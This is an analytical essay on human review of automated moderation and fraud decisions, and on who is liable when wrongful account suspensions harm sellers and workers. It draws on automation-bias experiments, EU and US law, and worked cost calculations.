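A reviewer probably helps most when she has information the software lacks. If both see the same profile, she can add only her judgment, which the experiments suggest often makes things worse. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, while AI can only draw on the past. A moderator who knows that a word became an insult last week has something to add, as does an appeals reviewer who can ask the user a question. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest designing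 systems so that people override them on grounds that only a person can assess.

Dividing the work between software and people can also help. A marketplace's software could compare the photographs with known fakes while a person examines the invoice, instead of both judging the whole listing. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in a similar way, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis found no such effect and Green cites studies in which explanations did harm.

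Reviewers should form their own view before they see the software's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed each defendant's guilt, correctly in two cases and wrongly in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the system's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

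However, the people who had judged first could then revise their answer, and only 43.2% were still right after seeing the wrong advice. That was not reliably better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. When the AI was correct, 35.1% of those who judged first got both cases right on their own, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the advice. Wrong advice caused the same pattern of harm in a larger experiment with 260 people and much clearer evidence.

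Changing the order on the screen is therefore not enough. A platform could save the reviewer's first answer and, when it differs from the software's, send the case to a second person instead of asking the first reviewer to reconsider.

In the example with 10,000 flags, having a second reviewer check each proposed correction would add 680 reviews. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, she confirms 180 of the 300 good corrections and about 15 of the 380 bad ones. If the platform overturns a decision only when both reviewers agree to, 335 decisions are wrong, compared with 500 with no review and 580 with one reviewer. This result depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. If the second reviewer repeats half of the bad corrections, 510 decisions are wrong, slightly more than with no review.

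Reviewers also need to find out how their decisions turned out. Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked it at work and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If a specialist checked 50 decisions that the example reviewer had overturned, about 28 of the reversals would be found wrong, and the reviewer would learn that she was giving too many people the benefit of the doubt. A random sample of 50 of her cases would include only about three reversals, so checking it would teach her very little.

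### The conditions reviewers work in

Giving reviewers more time is worthwhile only if it improves their judgment. Spending three minutes instead of 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 flags would take another 417 hours. If that cut the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn from 4% to 2%, they would make 190 fewer mistakes, which is about 2.2 extra hours for each mistake avoided. Most people would consider that worth the time for a courier's account but not for a comment under a video. None of the experiments by Sele and Chugunova, Agudo and colleagues or Gaudeul and colleagues varied the time limit, so we can't tell from them how large the real improvement would be.

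Targets can undo the benefit of extra time. If a platform scores reviewers on the share of decisions they get right, the reviewer in the example scores 94.2%, while a colleague who confirms every flag without reading it scores 95%. The colleague also finishes sooner and is never blamed for letting fraudsters back in. A platform that wants real review should count wrongly confirmed flags separately from wrongly overturned ones, so that the colleague's record shows she caught none of the 500 errors.

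Requiring reasons only for restored accounts, as in the courier example, would reduce the 380 bad corrections, but probably also the 300 good ones. Asking the reviewer to give a reason for every decision would be fairer and would give the platform a record of why it closed an account.

Moderators also have to look at the material that platforms want to keep away from everyone else. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Platforms can blur images, mute videos, limit the hours moderators spend on violent material and pay for counselling. Blurring may hide the detail that distinguishes news footage from propaganda, so moderators need to be able to switch it off.

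Protecting moderators probably makes their decisions more accurate, though there are good reasons to do it anyway. A tired or distressed moderator is likely to rely more on the software's suggestion, and an experienced moderator who resigns takes her knowledge of slang and local politics with her. Many moderators work for subcontractors, which can make both problems worse. A subcontractor paid per decision earns more when its moderators work faster, while the mistakes harm the platform's users. A moderator who notices that a rule is producing absurd results may also have no way to tell the people who wrote it.

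### Whether people find human review fairer

People want human review even when it doesn't improve the result. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should monitor algorithms used for important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and more than 30% chose 100. The participants were mostly young people at a leading technical university, with a favourable view of algorithms.

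The same participants usually preferred the model to an equally accurate person. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to hand over the prediction entirely, and 73% of the time when they could change the estimate afterwards. Those who could change it were also more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41), although their answers were slightly less accurate.

But they were making predictions about other people and were not being judged themselves. Studies that Green cites suggest that people see algorithmic decisions as less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A seller may well want a person to decide whether to close her shop, even if she prefers software for choosing her stock.

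A platform can make its decisions more acceptable by adding a human reviewer, even one who catches no mistakes, and this is a danger for users. A sentence such as "a member of our team has looked at your case" is easy to add to a notice, but it would mean more if the notice also stated what the reviewer had looked at and whether they could have reached a different result.

Preferring a human reviewer can still be rational. According to the argument from dignity, someone who has lost an account may want a hearing as well as a correct decision, and accuracy scores don't measure whether they were heard.

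Platforms could learn more about this by asking users after an appeal whether the process was fair. They should separately report the answers of people who lost their appeals, because almost anyone who gets an account back will be pleased with whoever restored it.

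## Who should answer for the outcome?

Even good reviewers miss some of the software's mistakes, and each one they miss can cause somebody a loss. Suppose a rival falsely tells a marketplace that the headphones seller deals in fakes. The marketplace licenses its fraud software from a supplier, and the software puts the chance that she sells counterfeits at 93%, partly because her prices are low. A reviewer who works for a contractor sees the report and the score, spends a minute on the file and confirms the suspension. The seller sends the liquidator's invoice two days later, but nobody reads it for a month. The marketplace restores her account after five weeks.

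### Four meanings of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the suspension, who must explain it, who must repair the damage, or who deserves blame. The answers differ for the five participants.

| | Caused it | Must explain | Must repair | Deserves blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | By confirming the suspension | What she looked at, to her employer | Nothing; she couldn't afford it | Only if she ignored something she had the time and power to check |
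| Contractor | By allowing a minute per file | Its quotas and training, to the marketplace | A share, through its contract with the marketplace | If it knew a minute was too short |
| Marketplace | By setting the rules and leaving the invoice unread | The decision, to the seller | The seller's whole loss, at least at first | If it knew about such mistakes and carried on |
| Supplier | By producing the high score | Where its model tends to fail, to the marketplace | A share, if the model was worse than promised | If it hid a known weakness |
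| Rival | By sending the report | What he based the report on | As much as anyone can recover from him | Yes, because he lied |

All five caused the suspension, in the sense that it might not have happened if any one of them had acted differently, so causation alone can't settle who should answer for it.

Asking who is to blame can't settle the question either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, tie blame for wrongdoing to intention, knowledge or control. The rival clearly meets this test. But suppose the report came instead from an honest buyer who mistook unfamiliar packaging for a fake, the supplier had disclosed its error rate, and the reviewer did what she could in a minute. Each of them might have a fair excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a culpability gap. It is older than AI, because large organisations have always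 spread decisions over many people, but software that nobody can fully explain or predict makes it worse.

The seller loses the same amount whether or not anyone is to blame, so the duty to repair her loss shouldn't depend on finding a culprit. Blame is still useful because people who can always avoid it have less reason to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against relying on new liability rules alone, because engineers and managers need to see preventing harm as part of their job.

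### Holding the reviewer responsible

The simplest rule is that whoever made the last human decision answers for it. The reviewer had the formal power to keep the account open, and a person who knows she must answer for a decision may take more care. US aviation rules similarly make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software controls most of a typical flight.

Elish (2019) objects that this can turn someone who had little control into a "moral crumple zone" that takes the blame for the technology. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The crash arose from how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certificate covered, so only the pilots could count as having failed.

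A supplier of fraud software can get similar protection by stating in a contract that its scores are advisory and that a person always decides. Every wrongful suspension then counts as human error, no matter how misleading the score was.

Elish also describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down over a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. The marketplace's reviewer was in a similar position, because the invoice that would have cleared the seller wasn't on her screen.

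In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned. She studied how the public assigns blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

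Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that requiring human oversight lets leaders take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame its operators when it doesn't.

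Platform users rarely learn who reviewed their case, so the reviewer is more likely to lose her job than to face a lawsuit. EU law bars platforms from punishing staff who overrule software that manages workers, but this doesn't protect the reviewer in our example, because she agreed with the software.

Some reviewers do deserve blame. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six people over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors, partly to restore suspended accounts and attack competing sellers. Someone who takes a bribe to suspend an honest seller has the knowledge and control that the reviewer with one minute and no invoice mostly lacked.

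### Holding the platform responsible

If the platform must answer for the outcome regardless of what the reviewer did, the seller needs to find only one company, the one she has a contract with. The platform also chose the software, the score that triggers a suspension, the contractor and the time allowed for each file.

This rule also prevents platforms from escaping liability by outsourcing. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause at work, but often not for harm caused by independent contractors. Without this stricter rule, a marketplace could reduce its liability by moving its reviewers to another company, even if their work stayed the same.

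Rahman and colleagues note that platform companies often claim to be intermediaries that merely connect other people. That defence is reasonable if a seller ships broken headphones, but weak when the platform itself closes the seller's account.

The main objection is that making the marketplace pay for what the rival did seems harsh, since even a careful marketplace can fall for a convincing lie. But paying doesn't have to imply blame, and the marketplace can pursue the rival for the money afterwards. It has his account details, while the seller may not know who reported her.

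Compensation is a weak substitute for checking the system itself, because a company may treat it as a running cost. If better review would cost €3 million a year and compensating wrongly suspended sellers costs €2 million, it is cheaper to keep making the mistakes. Some sellers would also rather have a working business than a payment for losing one.

### Making platforms justify the system

Green would shift attention from the person who made the last decision to the leaders who adopted the software. Under his two-stage proposal for government agencies, an agency first explains in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and shows evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body then reviews the explanation, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval.

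Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Blocking payment cards that a bank has reported stolen takes little judgement, so software could safely do most of it. Deciding whether unusually cheap stock is genuine takes more, so people should normally decide, and software should help only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

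Under this approach, the marketplace would test its reviewers before launch, much as the Dutch data protection authority recommends for reviewers already at work. If reviewers working under the real one-minute limit confirmed most suspensions of honest liquidators, the marketplace could add the invoice to the file or stop using price as a warning sign for such sellers.

Approval is harder to copy on online platforms. Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. A marketplace has no elected council to give permission, and fraudsters would benefit if every software update had to wait for a public meeting. A more practical rule would require platforms to provide a written justification and test results for each new kind of automated penalty, and let a regulator inspect them at any time.

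Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that giving social network users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre", because moderation at this scale is more than a collection of separate cases. She says regulators should look instead at upstream decisions, such as how the platform designs its systems. Her proposals include annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality assurance and audits. According to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, she also wants to protect staff who work for fair moderation from departments with contrary motives, such as a sales team that wants to keep a large advertiser.

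Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she argues that individual decisions are essential parts of any system, so a systemic approach has to include them. She also doubts that plans and reports would be more than theatre, and objects to giving a government agency control over the least visible parts of online speech.

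Her point about individual decisions is convincing in the seller's case. Audits can easily miss a group as small as liquidators, while several appeals with similar invoices could reveal the pattern. The seller's appeal can also restore her account, if somebody reads it. Klonick's worry about government control is more serious for political speech than for counterfeit headphones.

### Spreading liability along the supply chain

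Making the marketplace answer for everything can leave the supplier of its AI model with too little reason to fix it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why the company using an AI system may not understand its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also appear only when technologies from different companies are combined.

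For example, the supplier may have trained its model on shops that sell new goods at normal prices, where a one-third discount is suspicious. The marketplace then uses it on a site full of surplus stock. The model works as advertised and the site's rules are reasonable, but together they suspend honest sellers.

The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, without reducing the responsibility of the company that uses the system. If the supplier knew that its model misjudged surplus stock and said nothing, it should bear a large share. If it warned the marketplace and was ignored, most of the cost should stay with the marketplace.

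Outsiders often can't tell who contributed what to the outcome. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that researchers have documented relatively little about how companies in AI supply chains depend on one another. A seller shouldn't have to work it out. If she had to sue the contractor for 20% of her loss, the supplier for 30% and the marketplace for the rest, each could blame the other two.

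The seller can instead claim the whole amount from the marketplace, which then recovers what the other companies owe. The companies still share liability, but the seller deals with only one of them. The marketplace could abuse this arrangement by making a small contractor promise to cover every mistake. The contractor would have good reason to discipline its reviewers but no power to change the software, and it might go bankrupt after a few large claims. Contracts should therefore also divide liability according to what each company controls.

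### What the seller can claim in the EU

Under the GDPR, the marketplace is the data controller, because it decides why and how to use the seller's personal data. If she trades under her own name, Article 82 lets her claim compensation for financial and other harm from a breach of the regulation. The marketplace avoids liability only if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. In April 2024, in a case about the German legal database juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid liability just by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority. The marketplace is therefore unlikely to avoid liability just by blaming the reviewer.

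Article 82 also lets her claim the full amount from any one of several responsible companies, which can then recover the others' shares. But she has to prove that the marketplace breached the GDPR, not just that the decision was wrong, and that the breach caused her loss.

The DSA gives users a separate right to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of its rules. It requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely and diligent way, and leaving an invoice unread for a month seems to breach that duty. Her claim would then cover the weeks lost to the delay, but perhaps not the first few days. Unlike the GDPR's right to compensation, this one also helps a seller who trades through a limited company.

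Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the DSA. The Commission imposed the first such fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025, partly over its paid blue checkmarks. Fines may discourage future breaches, but they don't compensate anyone. If Uber's €825 million fine survives the appeal, the money won't go to the drivers the software locked out.

Article 37 of the DSA introduces some of the systemic oversight that Douek wants. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the platform complies with the DSA, including its duties on complaints and wider risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or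 why it won't. Article 41 also requires these platforms to have compliance officers who are independent of their operations.

This falls short of Green's proposal. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and it can usually launch software long before anyone audits it. An auditor may also find the complaint system adequate overall without looking at the seller's case.

Contract law can help her get the account back. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms on suspending accounts were invalid, because they didn't commit the company to telling users beforehand, giving a reason and letting them respond. Getting money is harder, because a platform's terms often limit its liability. Courts tend to enforce such terms more readily against businesses than against consumers, but even Mekić, who won most of his case against X as a consumer, recovered only part of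 a subscription fee.

### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a further obstacle for an American seller. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It separately protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable.

Courts have applied this immunity to account suspensions. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of a permanently suspended writer's contract and other claims because they challenged Twitter's decisions about what to publish. The immunity also protects platforms that leave harmful material up. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it even though the victim of a hoax had told the company about the posts.

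Section 230 immunity may not protect a platform that breaks a specific promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let people who had lost money to scam advertisements pursue a claim that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to act against such advertisements. A marketplace that promised to have a person read every appeal within five days might therefore be liable for breaking that promise. This risk also gives marketplaces a reason not to make such promises.

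Section 230 fits a driver's case less well because closing her account isn't mainly a decision about publishing information. But her contract may require private arbitration, and the company's terms may let it end the contract for almost any reason.

### Why product liability doesn't cover lost income

The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first because it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

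The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely economic loss doesn't create liability by itself, so a seller or driver who loses only income because of a faulty fraud score can't claim compensation under the directive. A driver injured by defective software in a car can claim the wages she loses because of the injury.

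A seller who became clinically depressed after a suspension could try to claim compensation for the illness. She would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused her illness. That is difficult to argue about a fraud score.

The directive is more useful to buyers. If a fake charger catches fire and injures someone, that person can claim against its manufacturer. They can also claim against the marketplace if it made the charger look like its own offer and can't name a suitable supplier or EU business within a month.

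The Commission proposed another directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Most suspended sellers therefore still depend on contract law, the GDPR and the DSA. Platform workers have a clearer right to compensation once their countries have adopted the Platform Work Directive.

### What a five-week suspension costs

Suppose the headphones seller has €8,000 in weekly sales and keeps 20%, or €1,600, after paying for goods, postage and commission. She pays rent and wages out of that money, and still owes them during the suspension.

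When she returns, her ranking has dropped because she made no recent sales. She sells half as much as before in the first week and recovers by five percentage points a week, so over ten weeks she loses another 2.75 weeks' worth of sales.

| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales missed during the suspension | 5 weeks × €1,600 | €8,000 |
| Sales missed while her ranking recovers | 2.75 weeks × €1,600 | €4,400 |
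| Storage of unsold stock | 5 weeks × €40 | €200 |
| Loan to replace the €16,000 that the marketplace holds | 12% a year for 5 weeks | €185 |
| Time spent on the appeal | 30 hours × €25 | €750 |
| **Total** | | **€13,535** |

Reinstatement returns her account and the €16,000 that was already hers. It leaves €13,535 unpaid, more than she normally keeps in eight weeks. That amount may be too small to justify a long court case, but it is well above the €5,000 limit of the EU's simplified procedure for small cross-border claims.

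The marketplace loses far less than she does. At 10% commission, it would lose €6,200 if all her customers left the site. If 80% of them buy from its other sellers instead, it loses €1,240. If half of those customers choose the rival who made the false report, and he has the same costs as she does, he gains €4,960.

A courier's loss is easier to calculate. If she normally keeps €500 a week and can earn €200 on another app, five weeks off the platform cost her €1,500. A courier in a town with only one app loses €2,500 from the same mistake.

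### Repairing more than the account

A platform could use its own sales records to compensate sellers for lost earnings without a lawsuit. It could multiply a seller's average sales over the previous 12 weeks by a standard margin for her type of goods, and let her prove a higher loss. New sellers have no such history, so the platform would need to pay them a modest fixed sum.

The parties may still disagree about when a suspension became wrongful. The marketplace could say that suspending the seller was reasonable until she sent the invoice. If it should have read the invoice by the end of the fifth day, it would owe compensation for 30 of the 35 days, which covers 86% of the sales she missed during the suspension. Under strict liability, it would owe compensation for all 35. Paying only for the delay is easier to defend when the platform gave clear reasons at once and had no evidence in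 the seller's favour. A platform that gave no reasons should pay from the first day, because the seller couldn't know what evidence to send.

Restoring the ranking costs the platform little money. The platform can leave the five weeks out of its calculations, so that the missing sales don't count as a loss of interest from buyers. Other sellers will fall as she rises, but they gained their places through a mistake. A listing restored without its ranking may get few visitors, as the bicycle teacher on Xianyu complained.

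Someone should also take away the rival's gain, or false reports will remain profitable. The DSA requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones, but this doesn't cover a rival who sends a single well-aimed false report. Platforms can also sue, as YouTube did in 2019 when it accused a man of sending false copyright notices against video creators and demanding money from them. He settled for $25,000 and apologised.

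People harmed by something the platform left up need different remedies. If a marketplace learns that a trader has sold an illegal product on its site, the DSA requires it to tell everyone who bought one in the previous six months, as far as it has their contact details, and explain how they can seek redress. It must do this even if no buyer has complained. A social network could similarly correct a false story for the people who saw it. In 2020 Facebook said it would show messages to users who had reacted to harmful misinformation about COVID-19 that it later removed.

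Some harm can't be undone this way. A woman whose intimate images spread for days needs the platform to find copies and block new uploads, and money may be the only remedy for the harm that remains. In the EU, a platform generally isn't liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly, so her claim is much stronger for the period after she reported the images.

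### Would platforms remove less, or admit fewer people?

Platforms argue that if they had to pay for every wrongful suspension, they would suspend fewer fraudsters. The seller's figures suggest they would, if nothing else changed.

Suppose a marketplace fails to suspend a counterfeiter. The mistake costs the marketplace €5,000 in refunds and lost trust, and it costs buyers and brand owners another €15,000. The marketplace suspends an account when it expects suspension to cost it less than leaving the account open.

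| What the marketplace pays for | It suspends when the chance of fraud is above |
| --- | --- |
| Only its own losses | 20% |
| Its own losses and those of wrongly suspended sellers | 75% |
| Its own losses, those of wrongly suspended sellers and those of buyers and brand owners | 42% |

With no liability, the marketplace suspends a seller who is probably honest, because she bears most of the loss if the suspension is a mistake. If it is liable only to sellers, it leaves a probable counterfeiter alone, because buyers bear most of the loss. It takes everyone's losses into account only if it is liable to both groups. This supports Rahman and colleagues' premise that platforms with several sides need accountability with several sides too.

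The table also leaves out the option of checking more carefully. Suppose an account has a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and a €300 investigation with a test purchase would show whether it is. Without liability, suspending the account has an expected cost of €124 to the marketplace, so the investigation isn't worthwhile. If the marketplace has to pay wrongly suspended sellers, the expected cost of suspending without investigating rises to almost €1,480, so investigating becomes the better choice.

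Whether platforms would admit fewer sellers depends on which losses they have to cover. Someone who sells €50 of goods a week and keeps €10 would lose about €78 in sales from the same suspension and slow recovery. If 2% of such sellers were suspended this way each year, compensation would average less than €2 per seller, compared with €260 in commission, so the platform would have no reason to turn them away.

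Liability for missed fraud is a greater threat to new sellers. If 2% of new accounts belonged to counterfeiters who each caused €20,000 of damage, the marketplace would expect to pay €400 for each new account, more than it earns from a small seller. It might then demand a deposit that honest new sellers can't afford. Limiting sales in the first month or briefly delaying payouts would reduce the damage without shutting honest sellers out. The same concern applies to workers, but in the earlier example of drivers accused of assault, full pay during suspensions added only five cents to each trip.

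The platforms' objection also overlooks that sellers already pay for these mistakes. The seller had done nothing wrong, and she couldn't inspect the model, give the reviewer more time or make anyone read her invoice. If one seller in 1,000 suffers a suspension like hers each year, the marketplace could compensate all of them by charging every seller about €14 more a year, and it could reduce that charge by making fewer mistakes.

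Platforms need protection from false claims for compensation. A counterfeiter might get his account back because a reviewer made a mistake, or because the platform failed to send the file to an outside body and lost by default. Neither result proves he was honest. Before a large payment, somebody should look at the evidence and decide whether the suspension was wrong. The seller shouldn't have to wait another five weeks for that decision, so the platform could pay part of her lost earnings at once and the rest when the review ends.
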